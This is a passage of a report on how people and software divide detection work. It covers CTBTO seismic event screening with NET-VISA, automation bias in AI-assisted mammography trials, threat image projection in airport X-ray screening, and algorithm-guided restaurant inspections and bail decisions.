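The 17% is lower mainly because the official bulletin leaves out many small events, and most events that analysts add are small. Wang and colleagues found that the added events had magnitudes centred on 3.5 and that half had fewer than four contributing stations. A rough calculation suggests that the figures are compatible. If 27 of every 100 events in the analysts' bulletin are added and 26.5 fail the official standard, the official bulletin has 73.5 events, of which 17%, or about 12.5, are added events. So 14 or 15 of the 27 added events would have failed the standard, compared with about 12 of the other 73. The periods don't match exactly, but it is plausible that half of the added events would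 fail, because half had so few stations.

The conclusion in Wang and colleagues' slides that most of the added events are infrasound events does not fit the other evidence. Qorbani and colleagues count only 53,500 events with any infrasound signal in the analysts' bulletin up to May 2023. Even if analysts had added all of these by hand, those events would make up less than a third of the 167,966 added events.

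Small events can be important. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, had a magnitude of only 4.1, and a state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The automatic list included all six North Korean tests. The events that analysts add are almost all natural or innocent, so their number measures how complete the bulletin is but is weaker evidence of how many secret tests the software would miss.

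### The event that disappeared from the list

Wang and colleagues closely examined one added event off the coast of central Chile. Its magnitude was 4.4, so its waves were about eight times as large as those of a typical added event. Eight seismic stations and one hydroacoustic station detected it. The first automatic list contained it, with a magnitude of 3.8 and signals from three or four stations (the slides give both counts). The second and third lists did not, so an analyst had to build it again.

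The software had detected the signals but misnamed nearly all of them. The signals at nearby stations began gradually and were hard to separate from the noise, while distant stations recorded the event clearly. To see whether the naming error was typical, Wang and colleagues looked at 4,845 earlier events in the same area. At the station near La Paz, Bolivia, the software had correctly named only 7% of the waves that travel just beneath the Earth's crust, compared with 63% and 69% at two stations in Argentina. When a wave is misnamed, the software calculates a different arrival time for it, so the signals from different stations no longer seem to come from the same event.

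That does not explain why the event was on the first list and then vanished. Gauthier says the likely reason is that the software's test of each event's signal quality is slightly stricter for the second and third lists, because those can draw on more stations. A small event can therefore pass the first test and fail the later ones. The stricter test makes sense on average, but here the software listed the event after one hour and had dropped it by the time a person looked.

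Showing analysts every event that drops out between the lists would be a simple remedy, but it would take a lot of their time. In October 2002, the first list had 638 more events than the third, so at least 25 a day dropped out. Most were probably false. Procopio and colleagues found that 91% of the two-station events on the first list, and 87% of the three-station ones, never reached the official bulletin. The data centre could instead show analysts only the dropped events that distant stations recorded clearly, which would have included the one off Chile.

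### NET-VISA

Since January 2018, a machine-learning program called NET-VISA (Network Processing Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis) has helped analysts with scanning. It does the same job as Global Association but uses probabilities learned from past data. Its model accounts for how often events occur in each part of the world, how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance, and how many false signals each station produces. The program proposes events, attaches signals to them, adjusts their locations, and deletes any that explain the signals no better than noise would. It also uses the absence of a signal as evidence, because an event probably didn't happen if a sensitive station nearby recorded nothing.

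*NET-VISA, a Bayesian method next-generation automatic association software* (Le Bras, Kushida and colleagues, 2017) reported that in early tests, 10% more automatic events matched the analysts' events and the share of missed events fell by 40%. These figures are consistent if the old software missed a fifth to a quarter of the events, close to the share that analysts were adding.

In the most informative trial, which was small, two analysts reviewed three days of data that had already been through the whole process, including scanning, and considered 116 further events that NET-VISA suggested. They accepted 42 (36%), of which six met the official standard. In another trial, the researchers removed the events that scanning had found over five days. The analysts then accepted 75 of NET-VISA's 177 suggestions, and 33 met the official standard.

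When the two programs ran side by side from July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's list contained 86% of the events in the official bulletin and Global Association's contained 70%. Slightly more than half of the entries on each list had no match in the bulletin. NET-VISA missed fewer than half as many events as Global Association, but analysts still had to reject almost as high a proportion of its entries.

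Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious each kind of error is. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) presents a combined score for automatic bulletins in which, according to Shashkin's accompanying poster, a missed event counts about ten times as much as a false one. With that ratio, a suggestion is worth showing if its chance of being real is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the two trials, analysts judged 36% and 42% of the suggestions to be real, so the program could have offered many weaker ones before the extra work outweighed the finds.

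Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, compared the bulletin from the 1,200 days after the program's introduction with those from two earlier periods of the same length. Analysts saved 17.9% more events from scanning, and their bulletin grew by 4.6%, or about seven events a day. A rise in earthquakes is an unlikely explanation, because the number of events on the old automatic list fell slightly over the same time. But the study had no group of analysts working without the tool, and other changes in those years may have contributed.

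#### Explosions in unlikely places

A model based on where earthquakes usually happen might be less likely to recognise an event where they are rare, which is where an explosion would be most suspicious. NET-VISA's designers allowed for this by giving every place on Earth some chance of an event. When they ran the program on data from 2013, that year's North Korean nuclear test had a total score of 821.5, with only 12.7 points deducted for its unusual location. For other events that year, the deduction ranged from 4.4 to 23.8.

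So an unusual location lowers an event's score by at most about 19 points more than the most ordinary location does. This makes no difference to a strong event, but a faint event with a score of 15 or 20 might be discarded as a result, and a careful violator could exploit that.

### Events that both the software and the analysts missed

The percentages of added events leave out events that nobody found. The three-day trial gives some idea of how many events were missed before 2018, but three days are too few for a reliable rate. If the analysts were right about the 42 extra events, the ordinary process had been missing about 14 a day, though only two a day were large or clear enough for the official bulletin.

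Even that trial could not reveal every missed event because, as Ali and colleagues note, NET-VISA works from the same detections as the old software. If the first stage of processing misses a faint signal at a station, neither program can use it.

It is also unclear how many of the events that analysts keep are false. The studies and the NET-VISA scores both treat the analysts' decision as the truth. In the scores, an event the program proposes counts as a false alarm if the analysts' bulletin lacks it, even if it was real, and as a success if an analyst accepted it, even if it was false. The seven extra events a day may therefore include some commission errors. An analyst who has just read that an event probably happened off Crete may be more likely to interpret a faint wiggle as its signal. Requiring signals from several stations reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because she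 looks for all of them at the times the program predicts.

A better test would use events whose time and place are known independently, such as quarry blasts or small earthquakes within a dense local network. Researchers could then count the real events missing from the bulletin and check well-covered areas for bulletin events that the local stations never recorded.

### Scanning as independent search

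The CTBTO has made scanning a fixed part of each day's work, so analysts do not have to decide whether to double-check the software. This is the closest nuclear monitoring comes to making independent search an institutional routine. It matters because the Sandia experiments showed that people are poor at noticing unflagged targets when they are busy with flagged ones.

But software helps with much of the scanning, so it is not strictly independent. Ali and Alamneh list three tools. One displays when waves from a possible event should reach each station, so that the analyst can look for them. Another, the NET-VISA button, suggests events. The third, manual scanning, is the only one in which the analyst looks through the recordings herself, and even then she partly relies on signals that the software detected but did not use. She scans manually mainly after large earthquakes and in regions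 of special interest. The published 17% combines all three, so it does not measure how much analysts find without a suggestion.

As now used, NET-VISA mostly helps analysts find more events. Analysts see its suggestions after they have worked through the main list, and the bulletin has grown since they began using it. If it had suggested only events that analysts would have found anyway, the bulletin should have stayed about the same size. In the trial, the program added about 14 events a day to a finished bulletin, but the bulletin actually grew by about half that. Analysts may have searched less by hand once they had the program, or the three trial days may have been unusual.

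Time pressure makes the automatic list more likely to replace the analysts' own search. Qorbani and colleagues report that at least 20% of the workload exceeds the unit's capacity, so it often needs two outside helpers. The official bulletin is now due within ten days, but the deadline will shrink to two days once the treaty enters into force. Manual scanning is an obvious place to save time, because nobody can see what a skipped search would have found. Ali (2025) argues that better automatic lists could "minimize reliance on scanning" and reduce the workload without lowering the bulletin's quality.

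In 2025 Working Group B, the expert body overseeing verification, accepted NET-VISA's list as the new starting point for analysts, according to CTBTO's annual report. The agenda for CTBTO's June meeting, *Online Technical Meeting on SHI Software at the IDC* (2026), also included updates on the program. With the new list, analysts should have fewer missed events to find, but they will lose the check a second program provides if they begin with NET-VISA's events and then scan with NET-VISA's suggestions. Ali and colleagues recommended swapping the two programs. If Global Association continued to run as a scanner after the swap, it would find few extra events, but it could preserve some of that check because its mistakes differ from NET-VISA's.

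The analysts' own search also affects the software, because NET-VISA is trained on the bulletin they produce. If they gradually stop finding the kinds of events it misses, later versions will be trained on fewer examples of them. Shashkin and colleagues now train it on five to ten years of data instead of the most recent two months. This slows any such drift, but it also means that a decline in human searching might take years to show up.

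The data centre could watch for this by recording which tool led to each added event and publishing the number of manual finds separately. A fall in that number would not be proof of a problem, since a better program leaves fewer events to find. Analysts could also search the raw recordings from a random sample of hours before seeing any list. If they kept finding real events that NET-VISA had missed, manual scanning would still be worth their time.

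### Who decides what an event was

An analyst in Vienna decides what goes into the bulletin, including an event's time, place and size, but not whether the event was a nuclear explosion. The treaty leaves that judgment to states, and the CTBTO gives them its data and bulletins "for their assessment". Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection, and the CTBTO explains that its Executive Council, made up of member states, must approve the request.

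After the analysts have finished, an automatic procedure screens out events that look natural. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham cite a warning from Working Group B that one of the procedure's criteria could screen out an explosion. A state that reads only the screened bulletin could then miss an event that an analyst had correctly recorded.

This division of labour takes some political pressure off the analysts, because they can add an event to the bulletin without accusing anyone. It also lets states look for events the analysts missed, since they receive the recordings as well as the bulletin, but how well they can do this depends on their own experts. The CTBTO reports that it has helped 17 states set up or revive national data centres since 2022. A government without one has little choice but to start from the bulletin, and it cannot request an inspection of an event it does not know about.

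## Breast screening and airport X-rays: tests of how to arrange the work

The CTBTO's analysts work through the software's list first and then scan for missing events, but the studies of their work do not compare this order with any other. In breast cancer screening, researchers have tried several ways of dividing the work between people and software. Radiologists read many mammograms (breast X-rays), few of which show cancer. Biopsies show whether a suspicious finding was cancer, and registries record cancers that appear later in women whose mammograms looked clear. Researchers can therefore count the false positives and many of the false negatives, which an inspectorate can seldom do. Real threats are also rare in airport baggage, so airports add fictional ones.

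European screening programmes commonly use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. Difficult or disputed cases go to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Double reading catches more cancers than single reading but takes twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

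In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. The experimenters made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
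|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops probably overstate the harm, because the comparison includes no grades given without suggestions. If the very experienced radiologists would have graded 65% of the images correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 points and right ones raised it by 17. Neighbouring grades can also lead to the same next step for the patient, so a wrong grade does not always mean a missed cancer or a needless biopsy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures do not apply directly to hospitals. Real software should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, but the Sandia experiments suggest that people may then catch a smaller share of its errors.

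Experience helped most when the suggestion exaggerated the danger. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found the same and included unaided readings for comparison. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called only 23% of the brain scans clear, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers called 63% clear with or without AI, though each group supplied only 30 such readings.

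Experienced readers may be less protected when software fails to mark something. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment by Taib and colleagues with radiologists who knew mammography well but had used AI little. On 14 mammograms where the AI had missed a cancer, they found 39% of the cancers with AI and 71% without it. On 14 where the AI raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. The false marks may have prompted them to look more closely and see that there was no cancer.

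Eye-tracking showed that radiologists searched slightly less when the AI missed a cancer, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47. This small difference seems unlikely to explain the whole loss. Some radiologists may have looked at the cancer but been reassured because the AI hadn't marked it.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the largest randomised trial of a complete workflow to report results so far. It assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that, in the AI-supported group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start,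 but the software hid its marks on the image until the end of their reading.

The last two rows of the table come from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Sensitivity here means the share of cancers that were found at screening, out of all those found at screening or in the following two years or so.

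| | AI-supported | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported group had 29% more cancers detected, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The result for cancers diagnosed between screenings is weaker. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

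AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than double reading, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer cancers between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have gone undetected for two years or longer. Finding them early may save lives, since many were small invasive cancers, but a few might never have caused harm. Undetected cancers also affect the measured sensitivity, which counts only known cancers. There were about 420 known cancers in the AI-supported group and 355 in the double-reading group. If random assignment gave both groups about 420, double reading found only 62% of them. Chance may account for part of the difference between the groups.

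The designers of MASAI wanted high scores to make radiologists more alert and low scores to make them less likely to raise a false alarm. Hernström and colleagues call this influence a "beneficial bias." Setter and colleagues proposed something similar for radar analysts, recommending a confidence level for each marked object.

The radiologists were instructed to recall every woman whose mammogram fell in roughly the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of this group. Rejecting most of these flags helped keep false positives down.

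The benefit of AI seemed to grow during the trial. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher overall, so it must have been considerably more than 29% higher among the rest. The increase may have been due to chance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had become used to the system and trusted it more as they learned what happened to the women they recalled. Satellite analysts would get much less of this feedback.

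MASAI took place in one part of Sweden and used one AI product. A new English trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Who looks first

MASAI tested a combination of the scores, the marks and the change from two readers to one, so it cannot show which helped most. Other studies have used the software at different points in the workflow.

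| Arrangement | Order of work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI as first reader | Software marks the image, then a person checks it with the marks showing | The person searches less where there is no mark |
| AI as second reader | A person and the software judge separately, then people settle disagreements | People dismiss correct flags |
| AI as sorter | Software decides how many people read each image | A target with a low score gets little attention |
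| AI after a recorded judgment | A person decides, then the software may object | The person defends a wrong answer |

These studies had different comparison groups, so their results cannot be used to rank the arrangements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, calculates a pooled effect for three of the main trials but advises against using it because the trials addressed different questions.

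#### AI as first reader

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists the mammograms of 220 women, already marked by a first reader. The study randomized whether the first reader was AI or another radiologist, and whether the second reader knew which.

The final decision was right 80.8% of the time when AI made the first reading and 85.0% when a person did, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. But the second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading if it came from AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reading came from AI or a person.

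Most of this extra scrutiny went to false positives. On their own, the AI and the human first readers each detected about 84% of the cancers. A second reader raised this to 90.7% after a human first reading, but only to 85.2% after an AI one. With 95 cancers in the study, the difference could be due to chance, though it fits the evidence that people are worse at finding things that software has not marked. A manager who saw how often these radiologists overruled the AI might have thought they were checking it thoroughly.

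#### AI as second reader

In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system read the same mammograms, and flagged cases went to a consensus discussion. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports what happened to the flagged cases.

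| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled after discussion | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The radiologists dismissed more than 95% of the cases that only the AI had flagged. Of the few women they did recall from this group, 22% had cancer, a far higher rate than among the cases that only a radiologist had flagged. This pattern could reflect algorithm aversion, but the radiologists may instead have been good at picking out the AI's correct flags, since they presumably recalled the women whose images worried them most. The 22% does not show how many of the dismissed women had cancer. The investigators planned to look for cancers that surfaced later among those women, which would help to settle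 the question.

An AI second reader also needs adjusting to the site where it is used. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on records from five British screening services. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the system cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. When the researchers installed it at working sites, its detection threshold needed recalibrating because the new images differed from the old ones. An office that checks satellite images could have the same problem whenever it buys them from a new sensor.

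#### AI as sorter

MASAI is the strongest evidence for sorting, and it kept at least one radiologist on every image. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation that cut human readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Using one reader instead of two would cut readings by only half, so a 70% cut means that no radiologist sees some of the images.

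A simulation of this kind counts only the cancers that radiologists found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* also covers those that surfaced between screenings. The software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of the later ones. For a newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. Many of the later cancers were probably invisible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 119 such cases and saw signs of cancer in 31%. Even so, an update can make a sorter better at flagging the cancers that radiologists already find without improving its performance on those that surface later.

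Sorting also affects how long people look at each examination. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied German software that tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" before anyone read them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these and 30 seconds on unclassified ones, no doubt partly because the tagged images were easier. They still sent 8,032 of the tagged examinations for discussion and found 20 cancers among them, about one in 400. An inspectorate looking for a hidden weapons plant might consider that rate worthwhile, though a hospital might decide that the effort would do more good elsewhere.

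#### Advice after a recorded judgment

The German software also had a "safety net" for the images it rated most suspicious. It gave no alert while the radiologist read the image. If she judged the image unsuspicious, it showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. The other radiologist would have caught some of these cancers anyway. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

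The study estimates that AI raised detection by 17.6% without increasing recalls, but it was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and they used it more often for examinations already tagged as normal. Before statistical adjustment, detection was only about 8% higher in the AI group and recalls were 16% higher, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the adjustment. Two of the study's authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

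Asking for a first answer ensures that the person forms a view before the advice can influence it. It also gives the office a record of what she would have decided alone, which it needs to calculate how often she follows good and bad advice. But she may become attached to her answer, as the national security forecasters may have been. The forecasting and aircraft experiments required a first answer from everyone, so they cannot show how much the requirement matters. The German study cannot either, because no group saw the same alerts at the start of a reading.

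For satellite images that an analyst opens anyway, a delayed alert seems the best choice on this evidence. It has few drawbacks and lets her search the image herself first. It can't help with thousands of images that nobody has time to open, which have to be sorted in some way. The office could then send a random sample of low-scoring images to a second analyst to find out what the sorter is missing.

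### Fictional threats in airport baggage

All of these arrangements depend on people staying attentive. That is especially hard for airport security officers, who look at bag after bag and almost never see a bomb. People who rarely encounter a target become less inclined to report one.

Many airports therefore use threat image projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the system inserts stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into those of real bags. Officers get frequent feedback on whether they caught these fictional threats, and the airport records the share they caught. Under EU rules, officers at many airports whose share falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

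At the airport in the study, officers caught 88% of the fictional threats, but that rate applies to real threats only if the fictional ones look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images, and the ratings imply that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Such problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. Officers might learn to spot these flaws instead of weapons, which would raise their scores without improving security.

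A fair test has to count false alarms as well as the share of threats caught, because an officer who stopped every bag would catch every threat.

### Seeded images for satellite analysts

An inspectorate could mix test cases with known answers into its analysts' ordinary work. To measure automation bias, it would need to vary the software's flags as well as the images. Removing the flag from an image of a known target would show how often analysts make omission errors, and adding a flag to an image of a harmless warehouse would show how often they make commission errors. The inspectorate would then have figures for its own staff like those the Sandia researchers obtained from online participants.

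Realistic test cases would be harder to make for image analysts than for airport officers. An officer sees a bag once, but an analyst who notices a new building will check last week's image and perhaps another company's, and she would then see that a building pasted into only one image was fake. Old images of real plants, taken before outsiders knew what the plants were, would avoid this problem, although experienced analysts might recognise the famous ones.

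The number of test cases matters too. In the earlier hypothetical, an analyst checks ten flags a day and finds a real violation about every sixth working day. Adding one flag a day for a seeded violation would raise the share of flags that deserve action from under 2% to about 11%, giving her more reason to keep opening them. But about six of every seven violations she found would be fictional, and she might start to treat a startling discovery as another test. Her score could also overstate her ability, since people detect targets better when targets are common. One test a week would instead yield about 50 results per analyst in a year. If she caught 88%, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, which is precise enough to identify a serious problem but not to rank colleagues.

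A test case that got into the real files could do great damage, as the false report about the Chinese cargo ship nearly did. At an airport, the system can reveal a fictional gun within seconds, but an analyst may discuss a suspicious site with colleagues for weeks. An inspectorate would need to keep a sealed list of test cases and check every finding against it before releasing it. It would also have to be able to prove to an accused state that the image used against it was genuine, or a guilty government could dismiss the evidence as one of the inspectorate's own fakes.

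Tests can also narrow what people look for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching scans for lung nodules missed a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. If every seeded image showed a cooling tower or a fresh trench, analysts could score well and still overlook an unfamiliar kind of plant.

Separate test sets avoid the risk of contaminating real cases. Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography* describes two sets of 60 difficult mammograms that 552 readers examined outside their normal work. On average, they detected about 90% of the cancers and correctly cleared 76% of the healthy breasts. Such exercises measure what people can do when they know they are being tested, but are less informative about how they perform in routine work when the software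 has flagged nothing for hours.

### Tumours do not adapt to the detector

MASAI could safely give most images to one radiologist because cancers do not adapt to the software that scores them. A violator, however, can study a detector's blind spots and design a facility to exploit them. A state that knew an inspectorate used the same rule would have a strong incentive to make its hidden plant score a 9 instead of a 10. The inspectorate could learn little from the trial's average results about how often such a plant would escape detection.

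Hospitals also learn most outcomes eventually, though the detection rate they measure depends on how long they wait. In the British study of Google's system, the first human reader had detected 43.7% of the cancers known after 39 months, compared with 73.8% for double reading in MASAI. The programmes differed in other ways, but longer follow-up gives more missed cancers time to appear. An inspectorate, by contrast, may never learn of a hidden plant, because it mostly learns the truth about the places it decides to visit. It will therefore discover many of its false positives and few of its false negatives.

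## Algorithms that tell inspectors where to go: restaurants in Boston and farms in Wisconsin

An inspectorate that learns the truth mainly about the places it visits has good reason to choose them carefully. City and state inspectors face the same problem with restaurants and farms, and a few agencies have let researchers study what happens when software suggests where to go. The inspectors in these studies were free to ignore the suggestions. This is typical, because EU and US rules leave the final decision to a person in most public-sector uses of predictive algorithms (Rambjer, 2025).

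### Three rankings of Boston's restaurants

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a pilot that Boston's inspection department ran in February and March 2016. An earlier draft with the same title, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, gives the details. Each of the city's 20 to 30 inspectors covered a neighbourhood for two years at a time. They were supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but reached only about 40% of them. Each violation counted for one, two or five points, with five for faults that could cause food poisoning, such as poor refrigeration.

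Before each of four two-week periods, the inspectors ranked restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. The city then added restaurants from two other rankings. One ranked restaurants by their average number of violations in past inspections. The other used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, trained on past inspections and on reviews, ratings and business details from the website Yelp. The city mixed the top restaurants from all three rankings in random order and asked the inspectors to work down the list. It told them that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but not that an algorithm had picked them.

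The table covers the 674 restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20.

| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Share visited | Violation points per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Random forest only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Past violations only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| More than one method | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

The algorithms' picks had 55% to 75% more violation points than the inspectors' picks, depending on how Glaeser and colleagues made the comparison. The random forest did no better than the simple average of past violations, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. Inspectors were about half as likely to visit an algorithm's pick as one of their own.

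These figures give a rough estimate of how much the overrides reduced what inspectors found. Across the visits in the table, inspectors found about 9.2 points on average. If they had visited only restaurants that at least one algorithm ranked in its top 20, the average would have been about 13, assuming that the restaurants they skipped were as dirty as those they visited. The mixed lists still seem to have helped a little. The average for all visited restaurants on the inspectors' own lists was 8.2, according to a 2019 draft of *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues.

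The assumption about skipped restaurants may be wrong, because inspectors could have visited the dirtiest of the algorithms' picks and left the rest. Glaeser and colleagues found that the visited restaurants did not rank higher on the algorithms' lists than the skipped ones. Inspectors might still have known something that the rankings left out, but they would have needed to know a lot. For the algorithms' picks to be no dirtier than the inspectors' own, the skipped restaurants would have needed to average about 5 points, less than half of what inspectors found at the ones they visited. Inspectors who could choose that well would probably have made better lists of their own.

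A more serious problem is that the inspectors' lists may not have been predictions. The city asked inspectors for the order in which they intended to visit restaurants, which could reflect a convenient route as well as the risk of violations. Glaeser and colleagues treat the lists as predictions because the department had told inspectors to put risky restaurants first.

### Whether the overrides served other aims

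Finding fewer violations could be acceptable if the overrides achieved something else. When city staff asked inspectors why they had not followed the lists, the most common answer was that the lists ignored distance. Glaeser and colleagues tested whether the overrides reduced travel or served any of three other possible aims.

| Possible aim | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
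| Shorter trips | Distance to the next restaurant visited and to the nearest unvisited algorithm pick | An algorithm's pick was often closer |
| Overdue visits | Days since the last inspection | 181 for inspectors' picks, 153 and 165 for the algorithms' |
| Serious violations | Average number of five-point violations | 1.1 for inspectors' picks, about 1.5 for the algorithms' |
| Popular restaurants | Number of Yelp reviews | 154 for inspectors' picks, 120 and 144 for the algorithms' |

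The differences in overdue visits and popularity favour the inspectors, but they are small enough to be due to chance. The travel test is also rather crude, because an inspector planning a whole day may sensibly pass the nearest restaurant to reach a street with four others on her list. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues judge the inspectors slightly more favourably, concluding that overrides were partly meant to serve other objectives but did not substantially advance those objectives overall.

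Glaeser and colleagues think the inspectors probably relied on rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said inspectors associated violations with older businesses, chains, seafood and cheap restaurants. The restaurants on the inspectors' lists had been open an average of 7.3 years, compared with 1.7 years for those on the random forest's list and 3.2 for those on the other algorithm's. Favouritism towards owners seems less likely, because inspectors changed neighbourhoods every two years and often did not visit the same restaurant twice in one year.

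The researchers also doubt that algorithm aversion explains the overrides, since nobody had told the inspectors about an algorithm. But the inspectors had just written their own lists, so they could easily recognise the additions as someone else's idea. They may have discounted the additions for that reason, as the national security forecasters discounted advice from both people and algorithms. The pilot cannot show whether the inspectors would have visited more or fewer of the added restaurants if they had known where the suggestions came from.

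The length of the lists may have mattered as much as what inspectors thought of them. The lists included 1,042 restaurants, of which inspectors visited 361, or about 20 each in eight weeks. An inspector typically ranked 15 to 21 restaurants for a single period, so her first list could have kept her busy for most of the pilot. Inspectors had to skip about two-thirds of the restaurants whatever their opinion of the lists. The city could have tested their judgment better by giving each inspector a list she could finish and requiring a short reason for each restaurant she skipped.

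Boston experimented with targeting for a few more years, then returned to its old system. Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 inspection departments and found that some had tried using data to set priorities, but all left inspectors considerable authority. Managers had plausible reasons. One said that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention around the start of the season, when they are busy and more likely to neglect hygiene, and that software might not take this into account. An inspector who overrode a list for that reason would be adding information. The Boston results suggest that most overrides added no information, but the pilot was too small to show whether a few inspectors used their discretion well.

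### Bail judges who override an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) could compare individuals because they studied US bail judges, who decide whether defendants go free until trial. Their 2022 working paper covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. A computer-generated report scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

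Some of those overrides reflect leniency or strictness, not a different view of who is dangerous. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had gone free instead:

*effect of discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share*

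A positive result means that the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate. The rate is hard to estimate because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But judges worked in shifts, so chance largely determined which judge got a case, and their defendants were comparable. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show roughly how everyone in that group would have behaved if released. The researchers extended the trend across judges to the point where a judge would release everyone in that group.

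They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Under other assumptions, estimates of the share of judges who did worse were mostly between 85% and 98%.

The paper's most striking claim is that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, but this is much less certain. The figure fell to 48% when the researchers counted only releases within three days of the hearing, and to 8% when they counted only releases without money bail. Judges may therefore have been fairly good at assessing risk but bad at guessing who could afford bail.

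The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to differ from the others in using information that was not in the algorithm's data, such as a defence lawyer's account of a defendant's ties to the community. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain people with low scores.

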